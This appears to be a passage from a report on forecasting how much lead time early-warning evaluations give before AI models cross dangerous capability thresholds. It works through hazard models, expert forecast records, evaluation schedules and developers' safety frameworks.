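A developer would rather know before training a larger model what it will be able to do. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict this from smaller models whose test scores were still no better than chance. They fine-tuned these models, which means that they trained them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models rose above chance at an earlier stage of their original training, and more examples moved that point earlier still. Snell and colleagues described the shift with

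E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where E is the training loss at which the ability appears after fine-tuning on D examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. Reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against versions with 7 billion and 13 billion. To measure the lead, they removed the most advanced versions of the smallest model until the forecast failed. The last column below converts their results into months, assuming that the computing power used for a developer's largest training run doubles every six months.

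| Test | Lead in computing power | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 12.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times | 11.8 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 7.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | 5.6 |

Snell and colleagues used only tests on which larger models were already known to succeed, so these leads have no false-alarm rate. Their one forecast about an unseen model was that Llama 2 would begin to solve a hard programming benchmark at about 325 billion parameters. They could not check it because the largest Llama 2 has 70 billion. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, which is a reason for caution about such extrapolation.

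Chance also limits how precisely anyone can forecast the point at which a capability appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition from hundreds of random seeds. At many sizes, some runs learned to add longer numbers than they had seen in training while others failed almost completely. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, even though a single run at each size could make the ability seem to appear suddenly. A developer that trains one frontier model sees only one of the possible outcomes, so it can forecast only the probability that a capability will appear.

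In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) made forecasts of that kind for reinforcement learning. A model attempts each puzzle several times, and training can teach it a rare but correct action only if at least one attempt in the group uses the action and succeeds. Before training, they calculated how many groups containing such a success each of 400 runs should have. About 10% of runs learned the action when the expected number was 10, half did at 35, and 90% did at 80.

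If we use this count as the time variable, a constant hazard that matches the middle figure would give 18% at 10 groups and 79% at 80. A Weibull model with a shape parameter of 1.5 fits all three figures, so the hazard seems to rise here too. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and changes to the training recipe shifted the number of groups needed for a 50% chance.

### From copying to dangerous capabilities

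Howe worked alone, studied one ability and ran the experiments on a single consumer graphics card. Some evidence also comes from larger models, where the previous-token head appeared before copying did in seven published training series from three model families. But each configuration had only one run, and the saved versions were too far apart to measure the lead well.

Howe also knew in advance what to look for, because earlier researchers had worked out how copying works. Most dangerous capabilities have no known precursor, and even finding one may not give much notice. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the attention patterns Pythia models needed for several simple tasks appeared between the same two saved versions as the ability itself. These versions were usually 1,000 training steps apart.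 A precursor can also appear abruptly. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derived mathematically that the previous-token pattern appears in a sudden jump as training data increases, in a simplified model with the standard form of attention. The warning would then begin only after that first jump.

A change of training method, which frontier developers make often, can also disable an alarm. In separate experiments on grokking, in which a model memorises its examples long before it suddenly learns the general pattern, Howe's best alarm rule gave a median lead of 10,400 steps. That lead disappeared when Howe changed the training so that the overall size of the model's weights no longer tracked its progress.

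Later training can also add abilities that the current score does not predict. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, gave the same reinforcement learning to two versions of one model that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. In their best runs, one version reached 8.5% and the other 55%. A developer that tests only the current version could therefore overestimate how far away a threshold is.

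A lead measured in training steps can amount to only hours. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) found that the copying mechanism in three models with about a billion active parameters formed within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. If Howe's 84% held for these models and a run lasted 90 days at a steady pace, the lead would be between one and seven hours. Under the same assumptions, the lead for an ability that emerged on the last day of the run would be about 14 days.

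Both figures are far below the six months that a developer might need to prepare safeguards. But the lead time is counted in training steps, so a developer that pauses the run when the alarm goes off can spend six months on safeguards without using any of it. A regulator that learns of the alarm from a report published after the run has no lead time.

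## Expert forecasts as a supplement to scarce data

Howe could add training runs until there were enough events to analyse. A developer cannot do that with dangerous capabilities, so it has to supplement the handful of observed crossings with other evidence, usually expert judgement, to estimate a lead time. Bayesian statistics can combine the two. The analyst starts with a probability distribution for the hazard, called a prior, and updates it with the observed spells to get a posterior.

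### Counting an opinion as events

For a constant hazard λ, the most convenient prior is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) exp(−bλ). If the spells contain d crossings in T months of exposure, their likelihood is λ^d exp(−λT). Multiplying the two gives λ^(a+d−1) exp(−(b+T)λ), which is another gamma distribution. The prior therefore works like extra data, with a as the number of imaginary crossings and b as the months of exposure in which they occurred.

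Suppose the experts' opinion is worth 2 events in 12 months. With the six invented indicators, which had 4 crossings in 30 months, the posterior is worth 6 events in 42 months. Averaging exp(−λt) over the posterior gives the chance that a new lead time exceeds t months:

S(t) = ((b + T) / (b + T + t))^(a + d).

For three months this is (42/45)⁶, or 66%. The data alone gave 67%, so this prior hardly matters, because its rate of 0.167 per month is close to the 0.133 in the data. Other experts might expect much faster or slower progress:

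| Prior | Median lead time under the prior alone | Posterior | Chance of more than 3 months | Chance of more than 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 events in 4 months | 1.7 months | 6 events in 34 months | 60% | 38% |
| 2 events in 12 months | 5.0 months | 6 events in 42 months | 66% | 45% |
| 2 events in 48 months | 19.9 months | 6 events in 78 months | 80% | 64% |

Each of these priors is worth two events, but their influence differs. The posterior mean of the hazard is a weighted average of the prior's rate and the data's rate. The prior's share is b / (b + T), which is 12% for the fastest prior and 62% for the slowest. The slowest prior has the larger share because an expert who expects slow progress in effect adds years of imaginary observation in which little happened. A forecast of slow progress therefore needs more scrutiny than an equally confident forecast of fast progress.

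### When the prior changes a decision

A developer that has just received a warning needs three months to put safeguards in place, and could pause training until they are ready. Without a pause, the chance that the safeguards come too late is 40%, 34% or 20%, depending on the prior. Assuming that a pause removes the risk completely, it is worthwhile when this chance exceeds C/L, where C is the loss from pausing and L is the expected loss if the safeguards are late.

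If being late is ten times as bad as pausing, the developer should pause when the chance of being late exceeds 10%, which it does under all three priors. If being late is only one and a half times as bad, the cut-off is 67% and none of the priors justifies a pause. The experts' disagreement changes the decision only when being late is between 2.5 and 5 times as bad as pausing, so a developer that works out its cut-off first can often act without settling who is right.

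More data would also shrink the disagreement between the priors. With ten times as many invented crossings at the same rate, all three priors would give between a 66% and 70% chance of more than three months of warning. The real record is much smaller, with three declared crossings in 38.7 months. For that record and a response time of six months, the priors give a 48%, 43% or 28% chance that the response would be late.

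### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasters have usually expected AI systems to pass tests later than they did. The largest body of evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose 2022 tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are known, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

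*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month through a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). AI Digest, a newsletter and website, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers and social media followers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored those forecasts.

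| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 (2022 tournament) | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Reached in July 2025 |
| Matching top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test (biology study) | After 2030, according to most participants | Reached by April 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 40% | 40.7% |
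| Score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, at the end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises to High in 2025 (AI Digest) | 30% | Rose to High |
| Longest task that a model completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 (standing panel, experts) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The virology result is the most relevant to warnings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. The experts therefore regarded the test as a serious indicator, but they thought AI would take more than five years to match that team. OpenAI's o3 did so within months of the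 survey. The median expert also thought that two safeguards, protecting AI models against misuse and screening orders for synthetic DNA, would remove most of the added risk in a similar scenario. A government that had planned to introduce them by 2030 would have had them in place years after AI reached that level.

General caution does not explain these errors, because the same tournament participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for domain experts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. An analyst with a good series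 of test scores should therefore compare an expert panel's forecasts with a simple trend line before giving the forecasts much weight.

The AI Digest's participants did better on benchmarks, perhaps because half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They were less accurate on OpenAI's risk ratings, which are real threshold crossings. Their 30% for biology and related risks can serve as a prior. If it is worth two events, the exposure b must satisfy (b / (b + 12))² = 0.70, which gives about 61 months. OpenAI declared its biology crossing six and a half months into 2025. Adding that event makes 3 in 68 months and raises the mean hazard only from 0.033 to 0.044 per month. One surprise barely corrects a slow prior. (The forecast also covered an ordinary year, with no warning in hand, so somebody who wants a prior for lead times should ask for a forecast that starts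 from the warning.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that a standing panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. These forecasts imply that the horizon doubles about every seven months in 2026, then takes at least three years to complete the next 1.2 doublings. Medians of separate questions need not be consistent, but such a large, sudden slowdown needs an explanation. The superforecasters' median year for reaching eight hours was 2028.

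Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd forecast a 97% score on FrontierMath in 2030, which was more aggressive than most forecasts, but models had reached 94% by September 2026.

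Part of this record is censored. Researchers can score a forecast immediately when a capability arrives before its median date, but they cannot show that a forecast for 2030 was too early until 2030 has passed. Williams and colleagues asked about 13 capabilities, and the institute counted one as reached and another as probably reached soon after the survey. The other 11 could still arrive after their median dates. Questions about a score on a fixed date, such as the AI Digest's, avoid this bias, and those forecasts were more accurate.

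Google DeepMind used forecasters in its early work on warnings. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described an evaluation paper that explored ways to judge how close a model was to succeeding at a task it still failed, and that included predictions by a team of expert forecasters. The announcement gave no dates for the predictions. In May 2024, it described severe risks as beyond the reach of existing models. About ten months later, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the company's cyber alert threshold, though not the critical level.

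### Early test results, slower practical help

Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

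| | Novices with internet only | Novices with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists made the worst forecasts despite knowing the most about the work, though the groups were small. If the two groups of novices were about equal in size, an approximate 95% interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 6. AI could therefore still have helped somewhat, but the interval excludes the gain of about 15 points that the median forecaster expected.

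Experts expected the virology test result too late and practical help for novices too early. Both errors shorten the predicted lead time, which is the gap between the two dates. If both errors are typical, the warning from a worrying test score comes years sooner than experts expected, and the gap before a real increase in danger is longer than they would have predicted. Moving every expert forecast to an earlier date would then make the estimated lead time less accurate. But one trial of the models available in mid-2025 is weak evidence, and developers may declare that a threshold has been crossed without waiting for practical proof. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its High rating for biology that same summer.

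### Davidson's model of AI timelines

Five years before the current disputes, Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used a hazard-style model for a much larger event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Each year of AI research counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses a first-trial probability, 1/N, and a number of "virtual successes", v, which represents confidence in that choice. After n years without AGI, the chance of success in the next year is

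1 / (N + n/v).

This is the yearly counterpart of the gamma update, which gives the same mean hazard, v / (vN + n), when a prior equivalent to observing v events in vN years is followed by n years without an event.

With N = 2 and v = 1, the formula becomes Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century rule for estimating the chance of an event from past trials alone. Counting from 1956, when the field of AI began, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it would also have given a 91% chance of AGI in the first ten years of research, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson preferred a first-trial probability of about 1/300, with one virtual success. The start date matters as well, because it determines how many years of failure count as evidence:

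| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, counting from 2000 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable around 2000, and philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols around 1650. The choice between 1956 and 2000 makes little difference if the first-trial probability is low, because a forecaster who expected a long wait learns little from a few decades of failure.

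The first-trial probability matters far more, and Davidson had to derive it from reference classes, which are groups of similar past cases. Ambitious technologies that a whole scientific field was trying to build suggested a probability between 1/3000 and 1/50. Technologies that transformed work and society suggested less than 1/130. Famous mathematical conjectures were solved at a rate of about 1/170 per year. Davidson considered this last class the least relevant, although it had the best data. Its rate may also be out of date, because Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. When Davidson defined trials by researchers' work instead of years, the central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. Defining them by computing power raised it to 15%. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

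One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" that could be given a sensible probability. Another, responding to *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, noted that mind reading and a cure for ageing belong to the same reference classes and should therefore get the same prior. Davidson had already partly addressed this by capping the first-trial probability at about 1/100 to keep the method from predicting too many transformative inventions, but the cap does not distinguish between inventions.

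Davidson also acknowledged that the model ignores how close current systems are to AGI and that the chance of success is unlikely to be constant. A model in which researchers must complete several steps in order gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades its estimates came within a factor of two of the simpler model's. This is a reasonable defence of the simpler model for AGI, which researchers have pursued since 1956. But a developer with a new warning is at the start of its spell, where the two kinds of model differ most. The developer also has test scores, which Davidson deliberately left out.

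### Pooling forecasts across developers

Developers know things that outside experts don't, such as unpublished test results, the size of the next training run and how well a new method is working. European rules already call for developers to forecast when their models will reach new levels of risk. Pooling those forecasts would combine private information that no single company or regulator has in full. Outside experts have tended to predict progress that was too slow, and company leaders progress that was slightly too fast, so including both groups could cancel some of the error.

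Developers also have a stake in the lead times they forecast. A developer that thinks a short forecast would lead to a pause or stricter rules has a reason to give a long one, while one that is raising money may prefer to make its progress sound fast. Suppose a developer's actual prior is 2 events in 12 months, but it reports 2 events in 36 months. With the invented data, this raises the chance of more than three months of warning from 66% to 77%. Taking the median of several forecasts protects against a single exaggeration, but not against an incentive that all the companies share. Outsiders can also misjudge these incentives. Some AI Digest participants gave low forecasts for Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores, but the companies reported them.

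Shared mistakes limit the benefit of combining forecasts, even if every forecaster is honest. If k forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the typical error by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). With a correlation of 0.5, averaging three forecasts reduces the error by 18%, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by only 29%. Treating three developers' priors, each worth 2 events in 12 months, as 6 independent events in 36 months would therefore exaggerate how much the developers know.

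A safer approach is to keep the priors separate and use the data to adjust their weights, as Davidson did with rival versions of the AGI model. Each prior's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to the observed spells. If the three priors worth 2 events in 4, 12 and 48 months start with equal weights, the six invented spells change those weights to 22%, 56% and 22%, and the pooled chance of more than three months of warning is 68%. Four crossings are too few to discredit either extreme, but a developer that keeps making self-serving forecasts would gradually lose influence.

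Formal methods for collecting expert opinion use similar safeguards. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists anonymous feedback over several rounds and weighting by past performance among the established techniques. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a protocol in which experts investigate a question, discuss it and then give a best guess and an interval. Setting a gamma prior requires the interval, because the best guess fixes only the ratio of a to b. Agreement among experts after a discussion is a poor substitute for the interval. After Parry and colleagues showed their forecasters the trial results and one another's answers, the middle half of the forecasters' predictions for the success rate with AI in a 2026 repeat lay between 6% and 7.5%, although the original result alone is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%.

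AI systems could provide forecasts from outside the companies' management, and on ordinary questions they are now about as good as the best people. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, at 12.08 points behind, so adding more forecasters to a pool does not always help. A prior for lead times also requires a conditional forecast of how soon the threshold will follow if a given warning appears. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional questions among those where AI forecasters' performance is still unknown. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) left open a similar question about whether human superforecasters can usefully estimate how much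 an AI capability helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.

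## How often to evaluate, given an uncertain lead time

Part of every lead time passes before anyone notices the indicator, and this delay depends on the evaluation interval, D. Another part, the response time R, passes while the developer prepares its safeguards. A developer with an estimate of the hazard λ can calculate how often its safeguards would be ready before the crossing for any D and R.

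### The chance that a warning comes in time

Suppose an indicator appears at a random point between two tests and stays visible until a test finds it. The wait until the next test, U, is then equally likely to be anything from zero to D. The safeguards are ready U + R months after the indicator appeared. With a constant hazard, the chance that the crossing comes later than that is exp(−λ(U + R)). Averaging over U gives

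P = exp(−λR) × (1 − exp(−λD)) / (λD).

The second factor is the chance that the next test comes before the crossing. The term exp(−λR) is the chance that the remaining lead time is longer than the response. The table uses the mean lead time of 7.5 months from the six invented indicators.

| Response time | Six-monthly tests | Quarterly tests | Monthly tests | Continuous testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
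| 1 month | 60% | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| 2 months | 53% | 63% | 72% | 77% |
| 4 months | 40% | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| 6 months | 31% | 37% | 42% | 45% |

A developer with quarterly tests and a two-month response has a 63% chance of responding in time. It can raise this to 72% either by testing monthly or by keeping the quarterly tests and responding in one month. The average wait for the next test is half the interval, so shortening the response by one month helps about as much as shortening the interval by two.

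Testing more often can't raise the chance of having safeguards ready in time above exp(−λR), the figure for continuous testing. To reach 90% with a mean lead time of 7.5 months, a developer would have to respond within 24 days even if it tested continuously. If the developer tests quarterly and needs two months to put safeguards in place, taking a month to reach a decision after each test lowers the chance from 63% to 55%.

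### Tests that miss the indicator

If each test catches the indicator with probability q, and a miss in one round makes a miss in the next no more likely, P has to be multiplied by

q / (1 − (1 − q) exp(−λD)).

With q at 70% and a two-month response, the chance of being in time is 43% with six-monthly tests, 55% with quarterly ones and 68% with monthly ones. Frequent testing makes up for some of the misses because the next test comes sooner. But a test that misses once may well keep missing if it isn't changed, as in Bova and colleagues' model of detection. If it always misses, the chance of being in time falls to 44% with quarterly tests and 50% with monthly ones.

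Anthropic has had to choose between frequent tests and careful ones. Its first policy set a three-month interval between evaluations. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that it completed one round three days late because its teams wanted to get better performance from the models. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best.

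The formula shows how much worse rushed tests would have to be to justify the longer interval. If the mean lead time is 7.5 months and a response takes two months, flawless tests every six months give a 53% chance of responding in time. Quarterly tests do as well if each catches 63% of indicators and the misses are independent, or 84% if every later test misses the same indicators. A missing prompting technique would probably cause the same miss every quarter, so Anthropic's decision is defensible if its rushed tests would have caught less than 84% of indicators. Nobody has published the sensitivity of such tests, so outsiders can't check whether this is true.

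### How long a response takes

Anthropic's log also gives rare evidence of how long safeguards take to put in place. On 15 October 2024, the company described ASL-3 protections it was already building, including classifiers that screen questions and answers, and a rule requiring several people to approve access to model weights. It activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 after another 219 days, or 7.2 months. This is an imperfect measure of response time, because the work had started earlier and the company might have gone faster under pressure.

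The warning that came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet preceded the declared crossing by only 87 days. Anthropic had its safeguards ready because it had begun work more than four months before that warning. At the same pace, a developer that began on the day of the warning would have finished more than four months after the crossing. In an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce interim risk to an acceptable level if it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately. Such interim measures shorten the effective response time if they work.

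OpenAI also prepared before it had a test result. Coulton (2025, *OpenAI*) reported on 10 December that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. A developer that prepares this way for every new model doesn't need an indicator to start its response, but it pays for safeguards that some of those models turn out not to need.

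Stopping a model is much faster than building safeguards for it. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false positive within another 30 minutes. OpenAI can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). These systems watch for bad behaviour, so they don't replace tests of what a model could do, but they could quickly pause a model once a capability test gave a reason to.

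If a pause removes the danger until the safeguards are ready, the response time is close to zero. The chance of responding in time is then 82% with quarterly tests and 94% with monthly ones, and only more frequent testing can raise it further. The permanent safeguards still take time. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because the company had not yet moved them to more secure systems.

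How much delaying a model's release helps depends on when the danger starts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches High capability, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. A developer can gain response time for a High model by delaying its release. Delaying release doesn't help with a Critical model that staff already use, unless they also stop using it.

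One developer's pause does not stop its rivals. The current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if others carried on with weaker protections. A regulator responsible for the whole industry therefore cannot count on one company's pause and has to be ready for the first developer to cross a dangerous capability threshold, whichever one it is.

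### When the hazard is uncertain

For a developer with a two-month response, the table gives the chance of being in time at the real threshold record's mean lead time and at both ends of its 95% interval:

| Mean lead time | Six-monthly tests | Quarterly tests | Monthly tests | Continuous testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 months | 35% | 46% | 57% | 63% |
| 12.9 months | 68% | 76% | 82% | 86% |
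| 63 months | 92% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

Uncertainty about the hazard matters more here than the choice of schedule. In the middle row, switching from six-monthly to monthly tests adds 14 percentage points, but the quarterly figure ranges from 46% to 95% across the interval for the mean. More frequent tests help most when lead times are short and hardly matter when lead times are long, so a developer that doesn't know which row applies risks only the cost of the extra tests by testing often.

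Responding faster also helps, and can help more than testing more often. With a mean lead time of 4.4 months and quarterly tests, cutting the response time from two months to half a month raises the chance of responding in time from 46% to 65%. This is a larger gain than switching to monthly or even continuous tests would achieve.

For a single decision, the developer can average P over its uncertainty about λ. Combining the real record with an expert prior worth 2 events in 12 months gives an average of 72% for quarterly tests and a two-month response, close to the 71% obtained by putting the average hazard into the formula. The average P is the right figure for comparing a schedule with its cost, but a regulator that requires, say, a 90% chance of being in time should also check how badly the schedule would do if lead times are short.

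### Safety buffers under steady progress

If models approach the threshold steadily and the lead time is always L months, the response is always in time when

D + R ≤ L.

With a lead time of exactly 7.5 months and a two-month response, a developer could wait up to 5.5 months between tests without ever being late. Testing every six months would leave enough time to respond in 92% of cases, compared with 53% if the hazard were constant and the mean lead time were the same. A developer that can track a score to a known threshold can therefore justify testing less often than one that knows only the average lead time.

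The safety buffer has to cover both the interval between tests and the time needed to respond. At METR's pace of one doubling of the time horizon every 131 days, a developer that tests quarterly and takes two months to respond needs to set its alert threshold at least 1.16 doublings below the capability threshold. A buffer of 0.70 doublings covers only the three months between tests. With that buffer, the developer would always detect the alert by the time a model crossed the capability threshold, but its safeguards would be ready in only a third of cases.

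Google DeepMind defines its alert thresholds in relation to the next full assessment, which accounts for the interval between assessments but not the time needed to respond. This omission matters more for protection against theft than for safeguards against misuse by customers, because the company can delay a model's release until the misuse safeguards are ready, but a thief could take the weights of an unreleased model.

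When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Raising the threshold reduces unnecessary alerts, but it also shortens the next lead time, so the company would need to check that the shorter time still covers both D and R.

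### What a lower alert threshold costs

Lowering the alert threshold gives more lead time, but more alerts will not be followed by a crossing within the stated period. The table below uses the first-passage model with the same 131-day doubling time and moderately erratic progress (σ = 1), and assumes quarterly tests and a two-month response. An alert counts as false if no crossing follows within a year.

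| Gap between alert and capability threshold | Mean lead time | Safeguards ready in time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 4.3 months | 55% | 2% |
| 1.5 doublings | 6.5 months | 84% | 6% |
| 2 doublings | 8.6 months | 96% | 16% |
| 3 doublings | 12.9 months | Over 99% | 52% |

Widening the gap from 1.5 to 2 doublings prevents about 12 late responses per 100 alerts and adds 10 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a late response is much worse than a false alarm. Widening it from 2 to 3 doublings prevents fewer than four late responses and adds 36 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a late response is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm.

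Most of these false alarms are early warnings, because in this model progress continues and eventually crosses the threshold. They still cost money, and staff may take later alerts less seriously.

The table also assumes that the developer knows the size of the gap. With the measurement error that ErnestScribbler considered, a gap measured as two doublings could really be only 0.8. A developer with uncertain measurements therefore has reason to set the alert lower than the table suggests and accept more false alarms.

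### What should trigger a test

The formula assumes that developers test at fixed intervals, but they can also test when a model has used a certain amount of computing power, when they finish a version of it, or when it shows signs of new ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies provide for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment.

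**Calendar triggers** are the easiest for outsiders to check, but a fixed interval becomes too long if progress speeds up. If the mean lead time halves from 7.5 to 3.75 months, a developer that tests monthly and takes two months to respond finishes in time in only 51% of cases, down from 72%. Testing every two weeks raises this to just 55%, whereas cutting the response time to one month raises it to 67%. To return to 72%, the developer would have to halve both the interval and the response time.

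Anthropic used to require a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in training and other techniques. Under its current policy, it instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research.

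The reporting schedule limits how long the public waits, but the company can test more often. A Risk Report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Assuming the full 30-day delay and a mean lead time of 7.5 months, an outsider who relied only on these reports and needed two months to respond would be in time in 46% of cases with six-monthly reports and 55% with quarterly ones. The separate analyses should improve those odds, but they depend on the company judging a model to be significantly more capable or more dangerous.

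**Compute triggers** make tests more frequent when developers scale up faster. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's original rules, OpenAI had to run dangerous capability evaluations at least every time effective training compute doubled. If effective compute doubled every six months, OpenAI would have tested every six months, while a developer with a fourfold trigger would have tested only once a year. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* favoured the twofold trigger. It cited evidence that an important ability, learning from examples in a prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and argued that a dangerous change could conceivably happen within a threefold increase or less.

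Howe's experiments support that concern, at least for small models. Copying appeared after about 1.19 times as many training steps as the alarm. If a developer tested at every doubling of training steps, about a quarter of runs would have a test between the alarm and copying, compared with about one in eight if it tested at every fourfold increase. Snell and colleagues measured much longer leads across model sizes, at 1.9 to 4.3 times the computing power. Tests at every doubling of computing power would catch nearly all of those, but tests at every fourfold increase would miss more than half of the shortest ones.

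A buffer measured in compute is also difficult to verify. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, but the company later admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer and that its techniques could not predict buffers confidently, so it had relied on rough estimates. If effective compute doubled every six months, a sixfold buffer would last 15.5 months. With tests at every fourfold increase, up to 12 of those months could pass between tests. In the worst case, that would leave 3.5 months, which is too short for a response that takes 7.2 months.

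Compute triggers also miss improvements that need little computing power. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs. To keep up, it had built a growing set of automated evaluations, alongside slower "deep dives" led by experts.

**Checkpoint triggers** tie tests to versions of a model. After each round of post-training, the stage that turns a trained model into a finished product, Google DeepMind checks whether the model's capabilities have changed materially. It considers information such as the model's size and general benchmark scores, and may add lighter versions of its early warning evaluations. It does a full assessment before first deploying a new frontier model externally, and repeats it for later versions only if a material increase in capabilities could undermine the case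 that the risk is acceptable.

This arrangement suits capabilities that rise in jumps from one version to the next, but it can still miss a crossing that happens during training or results from new tools after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for the second problem by treating the results of a one-time test as a lower bound on what users may later get a model to do.

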